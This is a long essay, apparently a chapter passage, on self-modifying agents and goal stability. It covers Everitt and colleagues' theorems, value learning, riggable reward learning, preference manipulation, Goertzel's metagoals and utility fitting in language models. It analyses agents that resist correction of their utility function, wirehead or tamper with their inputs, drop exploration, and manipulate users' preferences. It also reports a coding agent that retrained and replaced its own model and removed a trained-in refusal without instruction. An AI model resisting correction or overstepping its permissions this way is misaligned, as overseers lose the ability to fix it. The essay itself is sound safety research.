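At each time step *t*, the agent's action has two parts. It acts in the world, for example by making a chess move, and it chooses its next utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁, which can be the one it already has. The agent then receives an observation from the world, called a percept. A utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 at each step, based on the history of actions and percepts so far. The agent adds up these scores using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying the score *k* steps ahead by γᵏ so that later scores count for less.

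In a second version of the model, the agent directly chooses its next policy, the rule that determines its action after every possible history. The two versions are almost equivalent, because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that scores 1 when the latest action followed the policy and 0 otherwise. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a policy already covers every possible history. An agent that plays differently after a hundred games may still be following its original policy.

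The agents differ only in how they value an action. In the formulas below, *Q* is the value of the action, *h*′ is the history including the action and the resulting percept, and E is the average over the percepts the agent thinks possible. *V*(*h*′, π) is the value of everything after *h*′ if actions follow policy π.

A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment:

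*Q*ʰᵉ = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ · *V*ʰᵉ(*h*′, π)]

An **ignorant** agent scores the whole future with its present function, but predicts its future actions as though its present policy π will stay in charge whatever it does to itself:

*Q*ⁱᵍ = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ · *V*ⁱᵍ(*h*′, π)]

A **realistic** agent also scores the whole future with its present function, but predicts its future actions from πₜ₊₁, the policy that its choice will put in charge:

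*Q*ʳᵉ = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ · *V*ʳᵉ(*h*′, πₜ₊₁)]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the chess program earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing honestly. If it switches to "always 1", it no longer has a reason to play well, and its later moves earn only 0.1 per step by the old standard. The discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10, so a steady score is worth ten times its value per step, and honest play is worth 6.

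The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after switching, so switching is worth 10. The ignorant agent uses the old standard and assumes that it will keep playing honestly, so switching is still worth 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the move it makes while switching and 0.1 per step afterwards, so switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.1) = 1.5.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
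|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

Any agent that switches will in fact achieve 1.5 by the original standard. Only the realistic agent predicts this correctly.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 14 generalises the first row of the table. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always switches to "always 1". A score can't exceed 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and switching guarantees exactly that much. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will behave, because the agent still judges the future by the standards it will have then.

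Everitt and colleagues regard this as the most dangerous of the three designs. After switching, the agent might care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which would happen under what conditions.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same action in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. The agent predicts its future actions without accounting for the modification, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on it. An ignorant agent therefore has no motive either to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and it could ruin itself as a side effect of ordinary work.

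Something similar has happened with present-day agents. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a coding agent that was supposed to fix an application's wrong answers. Without being told to train a model, it retrained and replaced the one that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. In another test, after a complaint that the application refused too many questions, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the researchers had deliberately trained in. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reported that this refusal concerned the names of fictional competitors.

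Theorem 16 is the formal version of goal preservation. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent's policy has been optimal so far, and it considers installing a successor that would play badly after one particular reply from its opponent. By assumption, the agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, including that reply. Installing the successor is therefore worth strictly less than keeping the original policy, and an agent that acts optimally won't do it. The next policy must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the following step.

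The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as by swapping its policy for an equally good one. The new policy may even contain terrible actions for situations that the agent's own behavior will never lead to. Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. But that is also true of ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification and so might happen to leave themselves alone. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

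The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. If the chess program's function refers to the reward it receives, a realistic version would not replace that function with "always 1", but it might tamper with the chessboard software so that the software reports a win after every move. This is the delusion box again, and keeping the goal fixed does not prevent it.

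### Where the assumptions fail

In the utility version of the model, the agent can replace its utility function without changing anything else. A trained network has no separate utility function to replace, since the same weights encode its dispositions, knowledge and skills. The policy version of the model avoids part of this problem because the agent replaces its whole way of behaving. But the agent still needs a definite utility function to judge the replacement.

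In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a modern agent as a trained model combined with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and report that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. If an agent's goal is an instruction in a text file that it can edit, the agent can replace the goal in one action without changing the weights. The comparison with the formal model is imperfect because the instruction's effect still depends on the weights.

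The theorems also assume that agents know exactly what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Even slight uncertainty can lead an agent to give up a goal it is trying to preserve. Suppose someone offers the chess program an update that would improve its play by a total of 0.5 but would also install "always 1". If the program assigns only a 5% chance to the second effect, its expected loss is 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225. This is less than the 0.5 improvement, so the program accepts the update and loses its goal.

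Nobody, including the network itself, can reliably predict what an edit to a large network's weights will do. Fan and colleagues' self-editing model compensated by testing its edits, and withdrew most of them, according to The Rio Times. Testing is a reasonable substitute for prediction when the property of interest is easy to measure, such as accuracy at mathematics. But it might not reveal that the edited model had started to favour different outcomes.

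Everitt and colleagues also assume that modifying an agent doesn't change its beliefs about the world, and affects its later observations only through its actions. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. It's much less reasonable for a neural network, where changing the weights can change beliefs and preferences together. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that a self-improving agent may produce its own training data and even its own evaluator, so each update can affect the evidence for the next.

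A realistic agent could become something like a hedonistic one if it edits itself and the edited version then grades the result. The edited version would apply the new standard, so an edit that made the standard easier to meet would look like an improvement.

The theorems are also limited to changes that an agent makes to itself. Developers decide when to retrain most of today's widely used systems, so a model might have no opportunity to keep its current goals even if it had every reason to.

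### Goals without a separate utility function

In the comments on *The alignment stability problem*, Seth Herd doubts that tiling agent theory is relevant to any advanced AI made of neural networks like current ones. The goals of such a system may lie in distributed representations, patterns of activity in which many units each carry part of the content. Proving that a successor has the same goal requires a precise statement of that goal, and nobody knows how to extract one from such patterns.

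Herd accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent that chooses by consequences will try to keep its goals. But goal preservation works best when the agent has a single coherent goal. A system trained to balance several goals might end up with only one of them after enough reflection and self-modification, and it isn't clear which one it would keep.

The best reply is that an agent can have a reason to protect its goals without a proof or even a separate utility function. The forest's defender can refuse the drug without knowing any neuroscience. Likewise, a network that can predict roughly how it would behave after retraining could object without being able to find its goal among its weights. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has made a similar argument about networks with many learned values, which Turner calls shards. Turner argues that the dominant shards will try to prevent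 others from becoming more strongly connected to reward, because that would eventually weaken the dominant shards' influence.

Herd calls this a strong case but not quite good enough, because it may explain how a system avoids sudden changes in its central values but not how it avoids slow, subtle ones over years of learning. This seems right, since a system must foresee a change to refuse it. It has no reason to refuse a long series of updates if each seems harmless.

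Sengupta's design, called SEA, takes a more practical approach by restricting what can change. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can modify only a small adapter that steers it and the software around it. Each modification must pass a statistical check that produces a certificate, which an auditor can inspect. The checks are "anytime-valid", meaning their guarantees hold however often the results are examined. They also share a fixed error budget, which limits the risk of mistakes getting through over a long run of updates. This guarantee suits a network better than a logical proof because it doesn't require anyone to write down the network's goal. But it applies only to what the checks measure, so an adapter could alter the system's objective without lowering its scores.

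Herd's objection therefore holds against the proofs, but not against the motive they formalise. A capable network might well try to keep its goals, but these theorems don't guarantee that it would succeed. One commenter on Herd's post thinks the whole problem is more or less solved by value learning, in which the agent's task is to find out what people want. However, that approach changes what the agent has to preserve.

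### The price of a stable goal

An agent that keeps its utility function will keep it even if the function is wrong. Suppose the chess program's designers realise they wanted it to teach beginners, not just win. They propose a new utility function, under which the program would play instructive games that earn only 0.1 per step by the old standard. The realistic agent compares 1.5 with 6, as before, and refuses, because nothing in that calculation distinguishes a repair from sabotage.

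Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will resist such corrections. The worked example gives a rough measure of this resistance. If the program expected its designers to install the new function anyway, it would give up as much as 4.5 units of expected utility to prevent them, three quarters of its total expected utility. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, has to come from another part of the design.

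The agent may also stop some of its own learning. Learning how the world works leaves its goal unchanged and usually helps the agent achieve it. But a designer might also want the utility function to change as the agent learns more about what people value. The revised function will probably lead to worse choices as measured by the current one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer updates its utility function in this way.

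Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally so that it doesn't settle on false beliefs about the world. Suppose the chess program makes a random move 10% of the time, and random moves earn 0.1 instead of 0.6. Its average falls to 0.55 per step, for a total value of 5.5. If it can remove the randomness from the next step onwards, it expects 0.55 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.95. It will do so unless it expects to learn something worth at least the difference of 0.45 from the random moves.

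Schmidhuber is more optimistic about exploration, because a Gödel machine can run an experiment whenever it can prove that doing so would raise its expected utility. But it has to estimate that utility from its existing beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the experiment that would correct them may not seem worth running.

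## Utility functions that are meant to change

The chess program in the previous section would refuse to become a teacher, even though its designers had a good reason to ask. First specifications are usually wrong, and people's preferences change, so even a correct specification can go out of date. Designers therefore want a system to accept some changes to its utility function (corrections) and avoid others (drift). Both kinds of change replace one set of numbers with another, so to tell them apart the system needs a standard that stays fixed while the function changes.

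### Learning which utility function is right

In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. The designer supplies a fixed set of candidates, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, with a rule that gives each a probability based on the agent's history *h* of actions and observations. The agent chooses whatever leads to the highest expected value of

*U*\*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*U*ᵢ | *h*) · *U*ᵢ(*h*), summed over the candidates.

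*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about the proposal, illustrates it with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose one candidate utility function assigns 1 to a home delivery and 0 to a workplace delivery, and the other does the reverse. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, and the drone can check where the customer is, which reduces utility by 0.1. If it flies to either address without checking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it checks, the probability of the correct candidate rises to 1, and delivering to the right address gives a utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The drone will therefore check, and it would do so as long as checking reduced utility by less than 0.5.

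This works only because the drone scores each future with the probabilities it will have at that point. If it used today's even mixture, a delivery to either address would be worth 0.5 whatever the drone found out, and checking would reduce that to 0.4.

An agent that guards its current utility function has a reason to stop learning a new one. Dewey's agent doesn't, because learning never changes its goal. The post points out that the candidates and the updating rule together amount to one fixed utility function over histories, *U*\*. If the drone froze its probabilities at 0.5, it would deliver to the wrong place half the time, which scores badly under *U*\*. The drone therefore keeps learning for the same reason the chess program refused correction, which is to serve the utility function it already has. On this account, a correction is a shift in the probabilities that follows the rule,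 and drift is any change to the rule or the candidates.

The drone can learn the right utility function only if it is among the candidates. If the customer is at the gym and no candidate covers the gym, no evidence can make going there the drone's goal. Its designers might try to add a third candidate later, but the drone would have the same reason to resist as the chess program did. They could instead start with an enormous set of candidates. They would then have to specify what counts as evidence for each one, which is not obviously easier than writing down the right function.

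The scheme also works poorly with approximation. No real agent can consider every possible future, so it might look only a few years ahead. A commenter on the post imagines a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. Two years later, the hedonist will still be looking three years ahead, and will worry about repayment. By today's standard, the best plan therefore includes making sure the future self doesn't care. The agent's designer meant the three-year window to move forward, but to the agent this looks like undesirable drift. The post calls such approximations "sticky" and has no general remedy.

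### Evidence that the agent can influence

The drone can discover the customer's location but can't change it. But evidence about values usually comes from people, and an agent can influence what people say. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examined when an agent's present values would lead it to manipulate the process that gives it new ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later developed a general theory of this problem. It uses "reward function" for the standard that the agent learns and then pursues, so the reward function serves as a utility function here.

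In the main example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting whatever reward function the parent names. The banker's function is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can get the higher reward by asking the mother, which means it is choosing its reward function rather than learning it.

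Now suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But not asking her would score higher under both functions, 10 rather than 9 for a banker and 1 rather than 0 for a doctor, so the child has accepted a certain loss.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. The drone's process is unriggable because, before the drone checks, the probability of "home" is equally likely to become 1 or 0, which averages 0.5 whatever the drone does.

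Unriggability rules out the child's certain loss but not every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that will make it want its opponent to win instead. The program is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But it will press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

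The condition that excludes this is uninfluenceability. It requires the right reward function *R* to depend only on facts about the environment μ, so that the agent's history does no more than reveal those facts:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*), summed over the possible environments.

The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know what they will say. The child then learns the same fact from either parent.

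Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with simple learning agents on a small grid. An agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. Its reward function stayed an even mixture of the rewards for money and for the stethoscope until it asked, so it took the money for a nominal reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, it earned −0.1, while an agent that went straight to the stethoscope earned 0.9. So the motive to stop learning, which Dewey's scheme seemed to remove, returns when the updating rule depends on what the agent chooses to ask.

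One remedy is to define the agent's goal by a counterfactual. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it must instead maximise the function the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In the grid experiments, an agent of this kind used the answer the mother would have given under a default plan, and avoided the ordinary agent's mistakes.

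The remedy restricts the designers too. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They conclude that a safe process needs a rigorous specification in advance, including definitions of things like "asking" and "parent". Writing those definitions brings back the difficulty of making a goal refer to the right things in the world. Fixing the specification in advance also removes much of the designers' ability to correct mistakes they hadn't foreseen, which is what they wanted from an updatable function.

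### Refining a function that nobody can write down

In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain propose an approach that doesn't need a list of candidates. They observe that people can talk meaningfully about "human values" without being able to define them or even recognise a correct definition. They want an AI's utility function to refer to its target in the same indirect way. The AI should act sensibly on what it knows so far, look for information that clarifies the target, and resist attempts to redirect it to a different target.

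The paper points out problems with two obvious designs, which match the realistic and hedonistic agents of the previous section. The first resists improvements to its utility function, and the second prefers whichever function is easiest to satisfy.

Their partial solution is to define a process that would produce a sequence of utility functions, and to have the AI maximise the limit of that sequence, *U*∞. In their example, simulated human brains spend many simulated years discussing what people want, then pass their best guess and some notes to the next group, which starts from there. Nobody has to run this process, because it serves as a definition. The AI can use any method to work out where it would lead.

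Suppose the only open question is how much weight a medical AI should give to a patient's comfort, and that successive guesses would be 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the weight in the limiting utility function, *U*∞, is 0.7. An AI devoted to the first guess would oppose the second, but one devoted to the limit has no reason to defend any particular guess, and once it has worked out the pattern it will act on 0.7 directly. It will also resist anyone who tries to make it aim at 0.9 instead. That change would be drift, which alters what the AI is trying to estimate, whereas a correction brings its estimate closer to *U*∞.

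Skalse and Shovelain list several problems. The sequence might not converge, or might converge to the wrong function. The AI needs a good way to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. It also has to be quite intelligent from the start, which rules out today's reinforcement-learning agents. Finally, the process must contain all the information it will ever need. If the simulated people could ask for a new survey, the AI could influence the survey, and the learning would become riggable again.

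A commenter on the post objects that the hardest part of the problem is now hidden inside the process, and that if the AI can't estimate the limit reasonably well from the early steps, its uncertainty may leave it unable to do much at all. These criticisms are fair, but the reformulation may still help. Nobody has to run the process, so it can be extremely slow and use a huge amount of computation, and it might be easier to describe a good deliberation than to describe its result.

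A more basic worry is that deliberation may not lead to a single set of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several reasons why preferences change. Some change because a person learns facts or thinks harder, and in those cases an AI could reasonably aim at what the person would want if better informed. But preferences also change because people adapt to what is available to them, drift over time, or deliberately take up a new way of life. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an AI can't choose between them on that basis.

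### People whose preferences the AI can change

The standard model of a learning agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of "cognitive states" θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the AI's actions can alter θ as well as the world:

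*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* and cognitive state θ to *s*′ and θ′.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets Bob return to normal. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which Bob is judging:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
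|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the total of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time of the action. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 at each step, for a total of 100. Showing Bob conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The AI will therefore convert Bob. Over two steps, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so the AI has an incentive to convert him only if there are at least three steps.

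The original Bob would score the ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, and the converted Bob would score ten steps of nothing the same. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

They argue that common training methods resolve this ambiguity in ways no one chose. A recommender system that learns from clicks resembles the AI in the calculation above, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's ratings, resembles a criterion that counts only the person's final evaluation, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The model can therefore gain by persuading or flattering them. Under this criterion, the AI scores higher by converting Bob even if there is only one step, since the converted Bob rates that step at 100 and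 the original Bob would rate inaction at 10.

Another method learns a person's reward function once and then optimises it for a long time. This protects Bob if the AI learns his reward function before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if it learns it afterwards, it will keep him one and reverse any recovery. The paper calls this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy thoughts that the client would later have questioned.

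Satisfying an initial preference can even reverse it. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but anyone who becomes a poet comes to hate it. An AI that serves Derek's initial ambition will push Derek into poetry and keep Derek there, even though being a poet scores −10 per step under the preferences Derek then has.

These comparisons with real training methods rest on simplifying assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. They show what the methods reward but don't measure how much users' preferences have changed.

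Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria that a designer might choose deliberately:

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob once there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so any conversion that ends in approval can pay |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in a converted Bob; makes Derek a poet |
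| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person's values improve beyond that course; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how the person changes | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait, which pleases at once and costs trust later |
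| Privileged reward | One standpoint that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it; can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every standpoint the person could come to have | Permits only inaction whenever the standpoints disagree too much |

The last criterion is the most cautious. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among these policies, the AI chooses one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Bob, this leaves only inaction, because the original Bob rates inaction above everything else. That seems right for Bob, but a tutor or therapist that never influenced anybody would be useless.

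Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon protects Bob, but a longer one discourages clickbait, because the total then includes the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the person if the change is permanent and would raise the person's average evaluation in the long run. Their proof covers real-time reward in a class of cases with two reward functions.

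A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob may really be better off with 800 than with 100, but this assumes that a rating of 100 means the same from one version of Bob as from another. If the original Bob could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000, ten steps of conspiracy theories would total −100 and the AI would leave him alone. The converted Bob could then raise his rating of 100 in turn, and nothing in the model determines where this should stop.

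The paper's most important example for telling correction from drift has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can encourage her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates being encouraged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates being encouraged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana but would not want the other AI to convert Bob. A formula based only on the states, probabilities and rewards cannot support both judgments, because these are identical in the two cases.

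The model could be criticized for leaving out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories change Bob by misleading him, while exercise doesn't deceive Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing information, but doubt that anyone could elicit all of it from people, least of all as rewards. Their argument seems to hold against any criterion based only on which preferences a person has and how strong they are. It leaves room for criteria that also consider how the person came to have them.

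Several later proposals also allow for values that change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training an assistant to meet standards for its role instead of targeting preferences. A good assistant would let a person's values grow through reflection, exploration or choice, without manipulating or restricting them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not inherently bad, and aims to govern it responsibly instead of guaranteeing neutrality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation doesn't help by itself, because an assistant that targets a user's current inferred preferences still treats them as fixed. All of these proposals require people to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and that decision may need revising as norms change.

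### Limiting how far goals can move

If nobody can say in general which changes are good, a designer might settle for keeping them small. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes this for future systems that can rewrite themselves completely. Such a system would have a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. Goertzel prefers this to making some components unchangeable, a restriction he expects an advanced system to get around.

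The goal-stability metagoal uses a metric *d*, a measure of the distance between two sets of goals. If *G*(*t*) stands for the system's goals at time *t*, the system should modify itself so that, after each interval of length *N*,

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), for some fixed *c* below 1.

Each change must therefore be at most *c* times as large as the one before. If *c* is ½ and the first change has size 1, the goals can't move more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 in total, however long the system runs. In general, the limit is the size of the first change divided by 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.99 and the first change is still 1, the goals could move by as much as 100.

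Moderated goal evolution limits how fast goals change, but not how far they can move in total. The system estimates the most its goals could plausibly vary during an interval and steadily brings that estimate closer to a target. Suppose the target is 0.01. After 1,000 intervals, the goals could be 10 away from where they started, which is five times the limit in the first example, even though each step was less than a fiftieth of that example's first change. Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours, would take about seven months to make 1,000 updates. Some steps might cancel out, and if their directions were random, the distance would typically be around 0.3. But steady pressure in one direction, such as from a flawed reward signal, would bring the distance closer to 10.

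In practice the stable version may turn into the moderated one. Goertzel expects random disturbances from the environment to keep the changes from shrinking to nothing, so the goals will keep shifting slightly. The limit of 2 then no longer applies, because it depends on every change being smaller than the one before. The metagoal doesn't pull the system back towards its original goals, since the condition compares each change only with the previous one.

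Goertzel bases the argument for stability on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a function brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from every starting point. Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over the system's states, and argues that the metagoal makes the system's evolution contractive on average.

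The step from the metagoal to the theorem is doubtful. The metagoal limits how far one system's goals move, while the theorem requires two different systems to approach each other. If two systems start with goals 100 apart and neither moves by more than 2, their goals will always be at least 96 apart. If the evolution were contractive, the system would end up with the same distribution of goals wherever it started. That would be a kind of stability, but it would not preserve the goals the designer put in.

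Goertzel acknowledges that the proofs are rough sketches and lists seven ways in which contraction could fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence on behaviour, later self-modifications might erode it, rare events might cause large jumps, or the metric might miss the differences that matter. More elaborate versions let the system revise the metagoal and the metric too, as long as those changes also shrink. He presents the metagoals as something for developers to experiment with, and nothing yet shows that a real system's updates are contractive.

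Even a perfect contraction would limit a repair as much as a corruption of the same size. If the first change had size 1 and each later one was half as large as the one before, the eleventh would have a size of about 0.001. Designers who discovered a serious mistake then would be too late to fix it. Under the moderated version, a repair of size 1 could go through in 100 steps of 0.01, and so could a corruption. The slow pace would give people time to notice that the goals were moving the wrong way, but they would have to judge the direction themselves, because the metric measures only distance.

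## Whether language models have a utility function

Goertzel's metagoals require a way to measure how much a system's goals have changed between two times. The other proposals in the previous section also need a definite utility function, or at least a definite process for arriving at one. Nobody writes such a function for a language model. To apply these ideas to a language model, researchers must first find out where its objective is and whether it is a single function.

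### Where an objective could sit

Developers often use a reward model, a separate network, in post-training. They train it on people's comparisons of answers, and it learns to give each answer a number. It therefore has the form of a utility function, but the finished assistant usually runs without it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with the assistant's own values.

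Updating the assistant's weights doesn't change the reward model. But the reward model then has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, and its scores may become less reliable. Developers can retrain it, but that also changes what the assistant is trained to maximize. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the words that several reward models scored highest after 1,000 training steps and again after 9,578. For the one based on Llama, Meta's openly available model, "imagination" and "curiosity" headed the early list. By the end, "LOVE", "SUCCESS" and "LIFE" ranked above "imagination", and "curiosity" had dropped out of the top five.

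Some agents get their utility values by asking a language model what a person would want. If the model answers that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also answer that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers.

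The objective could instead be a written document, such as a constitution, in which a developer describes the values and conduct it wants from a model. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers how Claude should pursue moral values and how it should relate to Anthropic. A system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, can do a similar job on a smaller scale. People can read and edit both, which they can't do with a network's weights.

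A constitution or system prompt is not a utility function. It may include both honesty and helpfulness as goals without specifying how to weigh one against the other, so the network determines the tradeoff in each case. Updating the weights can change how the model interprets the document even if the text stays the same. A system prompt is at least part of the model's input each time. If developers use a constitution only in training, it influences the model only through its effect on the weights, which later training can overwrite.

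A network might also learn an internal estimate of how good things are. An essay from Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues that advanced systems will need one. A planner imagines many possible futures, scores each and acts on the best. The rules of chess supply the score, but no such rules exist for imagined futures in the real world. A designer who wrote the scoring function by hand would run into the problems of reference described earlier. For example, an agent that valued the sight of paperclips would have a reason never to look away from them. The essay concludes that the system must learn its utility function from examples, as a network *u*_θ(*x*) that scores a state *x* using adjustable weights θ.

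The essay also argues that a system may learn a utility function that is only roughly consistent, because removing every inconsistency takes computation, as does finding one to exploit. This answers a common argument for expecting exact utility maximisers, which is that other people can exploit an agent without a consistent utility function. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has nothing left.

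New data can correct or corrupt a learned utility function after release. A planner will also tend to find futures that the function overrates. Conjecture is fairly hopeful that the function will generalise about as well as the system's other abilities, since similar networks learn both. That seems optimistic, because a system's predictions can be checked against what happens, but there is no comparable check on its valuations. The argument also applies most clearly to systems that score imagined futures, and a language model might produce good answers without doing so.

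If a language model contains such an estimate, updating its weights could change what the estimate favours, how the network encodes it or how much the model's behaviour depends on it. A probe, a small classifier that reads content from a network's activity, could then go out of date.

The remaining possibility is that the model has many dispositions that apply in different contexts, rather than a single objective. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits was one such disposition. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Language models learn from the writing of people with very different values, and post-training may change the models' style more than their underlying dispositions. An update could alter one disposition and leave the rest alone, so a test in one context might miss a change in another.

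### Fitting a function to choices

Saying that a language model has a utility function could mean that the function summarises the model's choices, that the network computes it, or that it guides what the model does. The expected-utility theorem concerns only the first meaning.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair in both orders, because models are sometimes biased towards the first option. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to choose the ones most likely to be informative.

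They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies from one question to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the average for *x* is 1 higher than the average for *y*, and each variance is ½. The formula then predicts that the model will choose *x* 84% of the time. If the gap is 2, it predicts 98%. The fitting program adjusts all the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

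The evidence that a model has a utility function is how well the fitted numbers predict its choices, especially choices the program didn't use in the fit. The program will produce numbers for any set of choices, even when they can't predict those choices well. If a model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of averages can predict all three majorities.

By this standard, larger models did better. Their choices fitted a utility function more closely, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle. Larger models also followed the expected-utility rule more closely, giving a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, a value closer to the average value of its outcomes. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of the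 individual candidates winning.

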